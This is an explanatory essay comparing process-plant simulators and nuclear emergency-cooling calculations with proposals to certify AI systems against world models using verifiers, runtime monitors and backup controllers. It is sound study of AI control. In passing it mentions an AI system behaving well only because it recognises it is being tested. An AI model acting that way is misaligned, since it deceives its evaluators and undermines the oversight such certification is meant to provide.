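# What process plant simulators and digital twins show about certifying AI systems against a world model

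## Plant simulators, digital twins and the proposal to certify AI against a world model

A process plant turns raw materials into products, or fuel into power, by moving material and heat through connected equipment. Examples include oil refineries, ammonia works, gas terminals and nuclear power stations. Mistakes at these plants can kill people, and experiments on real equipment are expensive, so for decades engineers have tried things out on a model first. A *process simulator* is a computer model of a plant, built from physical balances, fitted data or both. A *digital twin* is a plant model that stays linked to one operating plant through that plant's measurements.

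Some AI researchers propose something similar for advanced AI systems. They would write a mathematical model of the environment in which a system will act (a world model), state formally which outcomes are acceptable (a safety specification), and let the system act only once they have a proof that its actions meet the specification in the model. This is called *world-model-based assurance*. The approach is new and has almost no operating record, whereas plant models have a long record that includes failures.

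### The models a plant runs on

Different people may build half a dozen models of a single plant over its life, for different purposes. A design flowsheet computes the flow, temperature, pressure and composition of every stream when the plant runs steadily. Companies use it to decide how large to make each vessel, and often whether to build the plant at all. A dynamic simulator computes how conditions change over time, such as in the seconds or hours after a pump fails or a valve sticks. Engineers use it to size a flare system, choose the pressure at which an automatic trip should act, or write a start-up procedure for a new plant. An operator-training simulator connects a dynamic simulator to a copy of the control room. Trainees use it to rehearse emergencies they may never meet at work, and in the United States candidates for a nuclear operator's licence take part of their examination on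 one.

Those models inform people, who then decide, whereas a predictive controller acts without a person in between. It contains a small model, often little more than a record of how each temperature or level responds to a step change in each valve's position. Every minute or so it computes the effect of possible valve movements over the next hour or two, picks the sequence that does best within the plant's limits, makes the first move and starts again from fresh measurements. A real-time optimiser with a larger model, usually of steady running, may sit above the controller. Every few hours the optimiser computes which operating targets would earn the most and passes them to the controller.

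An optimiser can turn a small modelling mistake into a large one. If the model overstates a reactor's yield at high temperature, the optimiser will choose high temperature because of that mistake. This is called *model exploitation*, which means that an optimiser chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

A digital twin can do several of these jobs. Operators use twins to decide when to take a compressor out of service or whether a new operating point is worth trying. Vendors apply the name loosely, sometimes to little more than a dashboard, so it is worth asking what a given twin computes and how often anyone compares it with the plant.

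### Physical balances and fitted data

The equations in these models come from two places. Some are balances, which all have the same form:

rate of accumulation = inflow − outflow + generation

The last term is zero for total mass, and for a single chemical it is the amount that the reactions make or consume. Balances are useful because they hold at any temperature and in any plant. But to use them, engineers also need the reaction rate, the heat-transfer coefficient and the friction in the pipe, which they take from laboratory work and plant data. Even a model "from first principles" therefore has fitted parts, and its errors usually come from those parts.

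Other models skip the balances. Engineers move a valve, record the response and fit a curve to it, or they train a neural network on years of operating history. These models are quick to build and can be very accurate close to their data, but there is no particular reason to trust them far from it. A plant can easily get far from the data because it passes through several *regimes*, ranges of operating conditions in which the same physical effects dominate. Start-up is a different regime from steady running because vessels are half full, pipes are cold, and liquid may sit where there is normally only vapour. The *validation domain* of a model is the set of conditions in which someone has compared its predictions with reality and found them good enough for a stated use. It is often much smaller than the range of conditions for which the software will return an answer.

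A storage tank is enough to show the main ways in which a model can be wrong. Let A be the floor area, h the level of the liquid, and q the flows in and out:

A × dh/dt = q_in − q_out

If the engineer has entered 10 square metres for a tank that measures 9, the model has a *parameter error*, a wrong number in the right equation. If a forgotten drain line from another unit also empties into the tank, the equation is missing a term. This is a *structural error*, and changing A cannot correct it. A model that starts out accurate can also *drift*, meaning that its predictions increasingly diverge from measurements because the system has changed since the model was fitted. For example, as the outlet pump wears, it moves less liquid at the same speed. The usual remedy is *recalibration*, which means adjusting the parameters until the model matches recent measurements again.

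The people who use a simulator are also a source of error. Competent teams given the same simulator and the same problem will get different answers, because each has to choose how finely to divide a vessel or which correlation to use. Nuclear engineers call this spread the *user effect*. In a *blind prediction*, the modeller submits a result before knowing the experimental outcome. This is a much harder test than matching known data, because the modeller cannot adjust the model until it fits.

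Plants also have *protective layers*, safeguards such as relief valves and automatic trips that work independently of the main controller, so they do not depend entirely on any of these models.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that testing can reveal faults but gives only weak evidence that there are none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well only because it has recognised the test. The paper concludes that high-risk systems need a quantitative guarantee, which it builds from three parts.

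The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Engineers may write it, or a machine may learn it from data. It must predict what happens after a given output in enough detail to express the harms that matter. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate.

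For the tank, the specification might be that the level never exceeds 4 metres. The world model is the balance above, plus the claim that the inflow never exceeds 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The verifier must show that the controller meets the specification for every inflow up to that limit, but it need not predict which inflow will occur. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation* if its set of possible outcomes always includes what really happens, though it may include much else. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and ask for conservative over-approximation where feasible. They suggest the same approach for people, whom nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The world model would include a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to check each of them.

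The certificate can be a proof of safety, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit which converges as the computer is given more time. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1, and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. At level 9 the verifier produces a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the computed one. These guarantees are all relative to the world model, so their value depends on the quality of that model.

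They also grade world models from 0 to 5, by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The right-hand column of the table below adds the nearest equivalent on a process plant.

| Level | World model | Nearest plant counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A controller that someone tuned by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network fitted to operating history |
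| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | None in common use |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A simulator built from balances, after expert review |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | None in common use |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A controller whose output stays between 0 and 100 percent whatever the plant does |

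Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, and cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where the operating environment is known or controllable. That rating looks too high for plant models. An ordinary dynamic simulator has no formal proof that it soundly abstracts the plant, and many of its coefficients are empirical. It is nearer Level 3, though it usually returns a single answer and Level 3 requires probabilities. The predictive controllers that move valves without human approval often use models closer to Level 1. The plant record therefore mostly covers models at about Levels 1 and 3. For environments too complex to model by hand, such as an economy or a sensitive ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machines to produce the model. They estimate that language models writing probabilistic programs could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly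 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. One system may also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

### Main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller

A certificate issued before deployment can go out of date, so the proposal includes a *runtime monitor*, which checks during operation that observations still agree with the model. If they don't, the operators can disable the AI system. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be unsafe, so Dalrymple and colleagues add a *backup controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor or verifier detects a problem and brings the system to a safe state.

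*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, describes a stricter version of this arrangement. Before the main controller takes any action, a fast verifier must certify that the backup controller could very probably recover afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. The verifier showed one step earlier that the backup could recover from the present state, so the argument carries forward from each step to the next, as in a proof by induction.

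The tank in the earlier example has a floor area of 10 square metres, and its backup controller only shuts the inlet valve, which takes two minutes. At the maximum inflow the level rises 5 centimetres a minute, so it can rise another 10 centimetres while the backup closes the valve. The main controller acts once a minute. If the level is 3.80 metres, it could reach at most 3.85 metres after the next action, and the backup could still stop the rise at 3.95 metres, so the verifier allows any action. If the level is 3.88 metres, the same calculation gives 4.03 metres, which is over the limit. The verifier therefore rejects any action that leaves the inlet fully open with nothing flowing out. The backup starts closing the valve instead, and the level peaks at 3.98 metres or lower.

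If the real inflow reaches 1 cubic metre a minute, the backup still starts at 3.88 metres, but the level rises 20 centimetres while the valve closes and the tank passes its limit. The backup controller worked as designed, but it started too late because the world model underestimated the inflow. A protective layer differs from this type of backup controller mainly in that it does not use the controller's model while it operates. A float switch, for example, shuts the inlet at a fixed level, although an engineer used some model to decide where to put it. The runtime monitor might detect the excess inflow in time if the tank has a flow meter and the excess builds up slowly enough.

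### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The programme behind that thesis belongs to ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA has put £59 million behind it. As its first director, Dalrymple planned a "gatekeeper": a workflow in which AI systems help scientists write the world model and the specification, people review every change to them, other AI systems search for a proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof. The guarantee would cover a whole family I of plausible starting conditions C:

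for every C in I, probability that the outcome is unsafe ≤ p

One sample specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on its theory teams, the teams' underlying task is to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models and soundly over-approximate a wide range of applications.

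The 2024 plan had three technical areas: the modelling language and proof checker, the machine learning, and applications. It was aimed at physical and operational systems. Dalrymple wanted at least one demonstration in a narrow domain, and listed candidates including electricity dispatch, clinical trials and aircraft control. Chemical processing was not on the list, although it meets most of his criteria. He asked for problems that science already understands in principle, that small disturbances do not make unpredictable, and that already have a working controller to use as a baseline. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the UK were starting work in the applications area.

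ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought a dedicated team would be much less valuable, because he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections on which power grids and water systems depend.

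In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. The reason it gives on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page has little to do with modelling. The original idea was to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper with much less risk than through a general-purpose chat interface. This assumed that the most dangerous models might stay out of open circulation, which ARIA no longer believes. The first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extending a few of them.

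Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it she moves the £18 million into the modelling and proof tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. She cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Physical systems come later, "as the underlying tooling and capabilities mature". For these she keeps the main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. An appendix of example domains includes industrial process control and water and wastewater operations, the closest the programme has come to the plants described above.

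Nothing since then has reversed the order. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate partner attacks each result. ARIA says the call is worth £20 million and will fund three to six teams.

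ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change is not evidence that world models of physical systems fail. But the programme has begun with software, where the world model is easiest to get right. A program's meaning is exact, unlike the friction in a pipe, although a proof about software still depends on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann leaves open another call for applications that year, but the programme is unlikely to produce a certified controller on a working plant in the time left. For now, the best evidence about models of physical systems has to come from the industries that already use them.

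### Why the plant record bears on the proposal

Plant engineers and advocates of guaranteed safe AI both trust a decision because it works in a model. A refinery lets a predictive controller move its valves on this basis. A gatekeeper would release an AI system's actions on the same basis, but with a proof replacing the engineer's judgement that the model is good enough. The proof would rule out wrong conclusions drawn from the model, but the model could still have wrong parameters or missing terms, or fail to account for worn pumps.

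The proposal's advocates themselves compare AI with nuclear power. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must all pass exceptionally strict certification, and argue that AI systems at least as critical to safety should face standards at least as strict. In an early description of its programme, ARIA aimed for guarantees of the kind "we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation". But people came to expect such guarantees from nuclear plants that have relief valves, automatic trips and licensed operators as well as models. Anyone who certifies an AI system to that standard will have to show what takes the place of those safeguards.

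## What a guarantee about a model says about the real system

Suppose a verifier has certified the controller of a storage tank. The operators want to know whether the real tank will overflow. To get from the certificate to an answer, they need an argument with three premises:

1. *Proof.* In the model, the controller always meets the safety specification.
2. *Coverage.* Within a stated domain of conditions, the outcomes that the model allows include everything the real tank can do.
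3. *Domain.* The real tank stays within those conditions for the stated time.

Therefore the real tank meets the specification for that time.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt a premise. The verifier establishes only the proof premise. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues formally define the specification as a function that takes a controller and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The real world is not an input. Coverage appears only in the less formal version of the definition, as over-approximation "if feasible". Where over-approximation is not feasible, a verifier can still issue a certificate, but nothing certain follows from it about the real tank.

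A model covers the real tank if the tank's state after a minute, described in the model's terms, always lies within the range the model allowed from the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a model a sound abstraction. If the level is 3.00 metres and the model allows anything from 3.00 to 3.05 metres a minute later, a real level of 3.03 is consistent with soundness and a level of 3.06 refutes it. Because soundness must hold every time, even a year of consistent readings does not prove it.

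Sometimes a proof can establish coverage too, but only relative to a more basic model. An engineer might prove that the tank equation is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, but the proof could still miss a forgotten drain line, because a tank with an extra drain obeys the same laws. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe. In a plant, someone has to observe which pipes exist and whether they are open.

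The argument also depends on the equipment on the site matching the equipment in the proof. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how anyone would know this, given manufacturing defects and hidden back doors. Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, provided people can also trust the hardware. This is a good answer for software, but it helps less when a contractor has replaced a valve with a slightly different one.

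### Soundness and precision

A model can satisfy the coverage premise without being exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees. That claim can be true without giving the exact temperature, and if the equipment is safe below 50 degrees, it is enough for the verifier. A model is sound in this sense if whatever it rules out does not happen, and precise if it rules out a lot.

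Engineers usually build plant simulators for precision, adjusting the model until its errors are small and average about zero. The real level is therefore above the prediction roughly half the time. Such a simulator may be excellent for planning next week's production, but if a verifier treats its single prediction as the only possible outcome, the coverage premise fails almost at once. To make the simulator sound, someone has to put a margin around the prediction wide enough for every error, including those that have not happened yet.

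The distinction matters because some objections to the proposal apply only to precise prediction. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires physically simulating an entire human body over several years. Perhaps the most advanced cell simulation of 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a guarantee needs much less. To show that a virus cannot infect anyone, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. As over-approximations usually do, this test would also reject some acceptable cases, including some useful gene therapies.

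Her answer removes the need to simulate a body, but the test is sound only if the list of ways into a cell is complete. Dickson had already mentioned that somebody could bypass the cell surface by using gene-editing tools to insert the sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Omitting that route is a structural error, so a wider margin on the protein calculations would not help.

Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra simulated springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. As she notes, that simplification has no certified error bound. A robot can win matches even if it misjudges one ball in twenty, so its success shows that a crude model can be precise enough for a task, but doesn't show that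 anyone can make the model sound.

### A tank with a blocked outlet

Take the tank from the previous section, with its floor area of 10 square metres and its limit of 4.0 metres, and give it a faster feed. A pump delivers 0.10 cubic metres a second and the outlet normally removes at least 0.05, so the net inflow is at most 0.05. The runtime monitor and the backup controller together need 180 seconds to stop the inflow. In that time the level can rise by

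0.05 × 180 ÷ 10 = 0.9 metres

So the backup must act by the time the level reaches 3.1 metres. The verifier confirms that with this rule the level in the model never passes 4.0 metres, and issues a certificate.

If the outlet then blocks, the net inflow doubles to 0.10 and the level rises 1.8 metres in 180 seconds. A backup that starts at 3.1 metres therefore stops the inflow at 4.9 metres, provided the walls are that high. The proof contains no mistake and the certificate still holds for the model, but it never held for a tank whose outlet can block.

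The engineer can fix the model by allowing a net inflow of up to 0.10. The backup then has to act at 2.2 metres, and the new certificate covers the blocked outlet. But the tank can now hold only 22 cubic metres in normal use, down from 31. There is also no obvious point at which to stop allowing for more inflow, since a second pump might start by mistake or somebody might open a valve from another unit.

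| Largest net inflow the model allows (m³ per second) | Rise in 180 seconds (m) | Level at which the backup must act (m) | Usable volume (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |

Allowing for more inflow makes the model sound against more faults but makes the tank less useful. A model that allows a little over 0.22 cubic metres a second is sound against a great many faults. But the backup would then have to act even when the tank is empty, and no company would pay for such a tank.

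Better equipment can restore some of the lost usefulness. If the company installs a faster valve that cuts the response time to 90 seconds, the rise with a blocked outlet is back to 0.9 metres and the backup can be set to act at 3.1 metres. The valve may be a better use of money than a more detailed model, because it makes the conclusion less sensitive to what the model leaves out.

Automatic emergency braking in cars involves the same trade-off. It uses a simple sensor and a simple model of vehicle dynamics, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers can give strong assurance for it within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it may brake when the self-driving system was already planning to steer round the obstacle, or brake hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough, and it can even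 cause a rear-end collision. To make the emergency brake act less often, they suggest putting a less drastic safety system between it and the self-driving system. This added system might change lanes early to avoid an object that could be only a cardboard box. Because it would use machine learning, they don't claim the same assurance for it.

### The chance that the model is wrong

No one can list everything that might happen to a tank, so some chance remains that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to include it. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. If the controller provably meets the specification in the model, then the probability that it does so in reality is at least

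(1 − ε)^n

The real system can violate the specification only if the model has been wrong at least once. The chance that the model is right at one step is at least 1 − ε, and multiplying over n steps gives the bound. This assumes that the chance of an error at each step is still at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. Without any assumption about how errors at different steps are related, the bound drops to 1 − nε.

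"Wrong" here must mean that reality fell outside the range the model allowed. A simulator that predicts a single exact level is slightly off at almost every step, so its ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

Suppose the tank's outlet blocks about once in 10,000 hours. For the model that allows a net inflow of only 0.05, this fault alone makes ε equal to 0.0001 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.9999 to the power of 8,760 is about 0.42, so even a flawless proof would support only 42 percent confidence that the tank stays below its limit for a year. The real chance may be higher, since a blockage does no harm while the pump is off, but the bound doesn't account for that. The model that allows 0.10 already covers a blocked outlet, so the fault adds nothing to ε, and the company gave up 9 cubic metres of volume for that coverage.

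To reach 99 percent over a year, ε has to be about 0.0000011 an hour, or roughly one model error in a century. Even then, model error could contribute a 1 percent chance of failure, which is a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that one of ARIA's sample specifications would permit. Keeping model error within that limit for a year of operation would require a model that is wrong about once in 10,000 years. Past a certain point, a stronger proof barely reduces the risk of failure, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from errors in the model.

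One response is to certify the controller for a shorter time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again, and Ammann argues that even short guarantees could be very useful. With ε at 0.0001 an hour, the bound for one day is 99.8 percent, but over 365 such days in a row it falls to the same 42 percent. Shorter periods make the verifier's calculation easier and keep uncertainty about the tank's state from building up. But they reduce the risk from model error only if somebody uses the breaks to look for errors, for example by checking each morning that the outlet is clear.

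The obvious way to measure such an ε is to run the model beside the real tank and count the hours in which the tank's behavior falls outside the predicted range. If N hours pass without such an error, and each hour is independent and has the same chance of one, the 95 percent upper limit on ε is about 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.0000011 would take about 2.6 million hours without an error, which is 300 years for one tank or one year for 300 identical tanks. A company with many similar tanks might manage something like this. It would be much harder for a one-off plant, and harder still for an AI system in surroundings that nobody has seen before.

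The calculation also assumes that next year resembles the years of observation. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize testing for the same assumption. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. ("Probably" is about right, because a vehicle that really failed once in a million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of passing.) But people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, and the earlier miles would then be poor evidence about later ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend assuming that conditions will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations. If they do shift, an ε measured before deployment may not limit the error rate afterwards. The ε also has to hold for the actions this particular controller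 will choose, which may be quite different from what human operators did while engineers were collecting the data.

So the coverage premise has the same weakness that was the reason for wanting a proof instead of tests. The proposal still helps, because engineers test the model instead of the AI system and can reuse a tested model when a new AI system arrives. Physical equipment also can't recognise a test and behave better during it, as an AI system might. But the guarantee can't be much stronger than the evidence for ε, which for rare faults comes mostly from experience with similar equipment and engineers' analysis of what could break.

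Dalrymple and colleagues would also let the verifier use many candidate models, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. This helps when the right model is among the candidates. If the outlet stays open in all of them, the average will look as safe as any single model.

### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann on models and reality

Dickson's central objection is that mathematical proofs concern symbols, and that any guarantee will apply at best to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes around 20 percent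 of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave around 80 percent of the risk.

Dickson is right about what a proof establishes, but a simplified model can still be sound. The tank model that allows a net inflow of 0.10 ignores temperature, waves and the composition of the liquid, yet it can support a true conclusion about overflow. Dickson also says that a guarantee would require detailed and complete data on initial conditions. That is more than the tank requires, since the operators only need to know that the level is below 2.2 metres. If their gauge can be wrong by 5 centimetres, they can set the backup to act at 2.15 metres. Ammann makes the same reply in general terms, and her argument is stronger than Dickson's where a few bounds are enough.

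Another of Ammann's replies is weaker. Dickson says that engineers give estimates for physical systems, never guarantees. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also set an upper limit on the chance of failure. But that limit is still a result about the model. A proven limit of 1 percent is a weaker claim than a proof of zero, yet it depends just as much on whether the model matches the real tank.

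Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says of the safety problem in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that, under this proposal, "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from conventional safety engineering. A guard that checks proposed actions against a model depends on that model, so engineers must either assure the model or base the guard on a different model that they have assured.

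Moving the problem from the controller to the world model can still be very useful. It is very hard to tell whether a large neural network is safe, but a plant engineer can work out whether an outlet can block and how fast the operators can stop the pump. The move helps if the model is easier to inspect than the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are simpler than any strategy for playing well. If the world model is itself a large neural network, people have only exchanged one opaque system for another. Threat modelling complements the proposal, because an engineer would use it to identify the blocked outlet as a hazard, and the verifier could then check that the controller copes with it.

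Sometimes a proof leaves the hard question to someone else. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote that DNA proposal and the 2024 paper, answers in a comment on Ammann's article that he meant a narrower proof, which would show only that the machine makes nothing outside a biosafety board's list of safe sequences. This is far easier to prove, but the board then has the hard job of deciding which sequences are safe. Similarly, an engineer could certify that the tank's inlet valve closes at 3.1 metres and leave someone else to decide whether 3.1 is low enough.

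Ammann and the 2024 paper both reply that every safety method rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some methods assume much less than others. If the tank's only source is a vessel holding 20 cubic metres, and the tank's level starts below 2 metres, then the level can't pass 4 metres whatever the outlet and the controller do. That conclusion assumes little more than a mass balance and a correct drawing of the pipes. A world model also makes explicit only the assumptions that the modeller wrote down. Someone who reads the figure of 0.05 in the tank model can ask whether the outlet might block, but can't learn from the model about a drain line that the modeller forgot.

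Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world is possible too. This inference is weak because a planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier has to rule out every course that fails, using a model that people can check.

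A guarantee that depends on a domain premise needs runtime monitoring to check that the premise still holds, although a monitor takes time to detect a change. A comment on Ammann's article, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, overlooks this when it says that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The objection is fairer as a complaint about the word "guarantee", which many readers will take to be unconditional. The comment also calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations that are also useful. The tank example shows that useful sound models can exist for simple equipment, but that they quickly become useless as the list of faults grows.

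The same commenter accuses advocates of talking about well-understood, closed domains when they defend the method's feasibility, but about AI in general when they argue for its importance. Ammann does limit her recommendation to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she doesn't expect the approach to work for chatbots. Process plants fit her description about as well as anything does. If engineers struggle to establish coverage there, they will probably struggle in most of the other domains she recommends it for.

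## Plants whose safety case rests on a simulation

A safety case is the written argument that a plant is safe enough to run. In a few industries, its main evidence is a simulation, because nobody will deliberately cause a full-scale accident as a test. The best-documented example is probably emergency cooling in American nuclear power plants. For half a century, US regulators have let reactors run based partly on a calculated temperature, which is about as close as any industry has come to world-model-based assurance.

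### A broken pipe and a limit of 2,200 °F

Most power reactors cool their fuel with water under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes to steam and escapes within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at around 6 percent of full power. The fuel sits in thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the cladding brittle. Emergency pumps and pressurised tanks must refill the reactor vessel before the cladding crumbles, because a heap of fragments would be much harder to cool.

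The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, section 50.46 of the federal regulations, requires a plant's owner to calculate what would happen in pipe breaks of many sizes and in many places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. The calculations must cover enough breaks for the owner to be confident of having found the worst. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may consume no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the reaction may produce no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat does.

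These limits are a safety specification, and the "evaluation model" that the rule requires is a world model. The rule defines this model to include the software, the assumptions, the parameter values and the procedure for handling inputs and outputs. This broad definition matters because the software alone doesn't determine the result, a problem known as the user effect.

*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) explains that regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits to keep the fuel in a shape that water can cool. The limits are substitutes for that aim. A computer can easily check whether a temperature is below 2,200 °F, but only experiments can show that fuel below that temperature stays in one piece.

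### The pessimistic rules of 1974

When regulators wrote the rule in 1974, they knew little about how well emergency cooling would work. They responded by fixing many parts of the calculation at deliberately pessimistic values. The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* contains these requirements, including the following:

| Part of the calculation | What Appendix K prescribes |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | Normally at least 1.02 times the licensed power |
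| Heat from decaying fission products | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard |
| Reaction of zirconium with steam | An equation from 1962, with no shortage of steam to slow the reaction |
| Emergency water injected while escaping steam may sweep it past the core | All of it counts as lost |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has already happened |
| Slow refilling of the core, below one inch a second | Only steam cools the fuel |

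It isn't always obvious which assumption is pessimistic, so Appendix K requires the engineer to try several. The engineer must calculate the flow through the break with at least three values of a discharge coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0, and try lower values if the highest temperature occurs there. The engineer must also assume that the main coolant pumps are either jammed or spinning freely during refilling, whichever gives the hotter fuel.

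Appendix K also ties the calculation to experiments. In a test series called FLECHT, engineers flooded full-length bundles of electrically heated rods, which stood in for fuel, and measured how quickly the water cooled them. A modeller may use these results for faster refilling, but must show that any new formula fitted to them is pessimistic over the range of conditions in the accident. Other formulas predict when boiling water stops cooling a surface well, and the program itself must check that conditions stay within their validation domain, which is the range their developers specified.

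By 1988, further research had shown that real cladding temperatures would be far below the calculated ones. In the Federal Register (1988), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that one full-scale test of emergency water bypassing the core had shown a larger safety margin than small-scale tests had suggested. Experiments like these are the main evidence that the models work, because no commercial reactor has ever had its largest pipe break.

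The research also found that one of the formulas on Appendix K's approved list, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, overestimated the cooling of the fuel under some conditions, which could make the calculated fuel temperature too low. The NRC took it off the list but let owners keep it in existing models, because comparisons with the NRC's own realistic codes showed that those models were still pessimistic overall. An owner who changed a model so that its calculated temperature fell by 50 °F or more would lose this permission. The NRC worried that a lower calculated temperature could let the owner raise the reactor's peak power while relying on a formula known to be wrong.

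This episode is the best argument for generous margins, since they covered an error that went unnoticed when the 1974 rules were written. But nobody had proved that the margins would be large enough. Appendix K combines pessimistic assumptions about a few numbers, and the result is probably sound for those numbers, meaning that the real temperature will be lower. There is no formal proof of this, and a large enough missing effect could still exceed the margin.

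According to the NRC, the pessimism also restricted the operation of some reactors unnecessarily, raised the cost of electricity and might lead to worse cooling designs and operating procedures. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC had already asked the industry for more realistic models of small breaks, which are more likely than large ones. One commenter on the 1988 change said there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty does, and that spending the money elsewhere could improve safety more. By this reasoning, operators who learn more about their equipment can run a plant closer to the limit, much as a faster valve restored the tank's usable volume.

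### How engineers test a realistic model

Since 1988, owners have been able either to keep to Appendix K or to use a realistic model of the accident, estimate its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. The NRC accepts the 95th percentile for this purpose, but concedes that the calculations are too complex for a totally rigorous probability.

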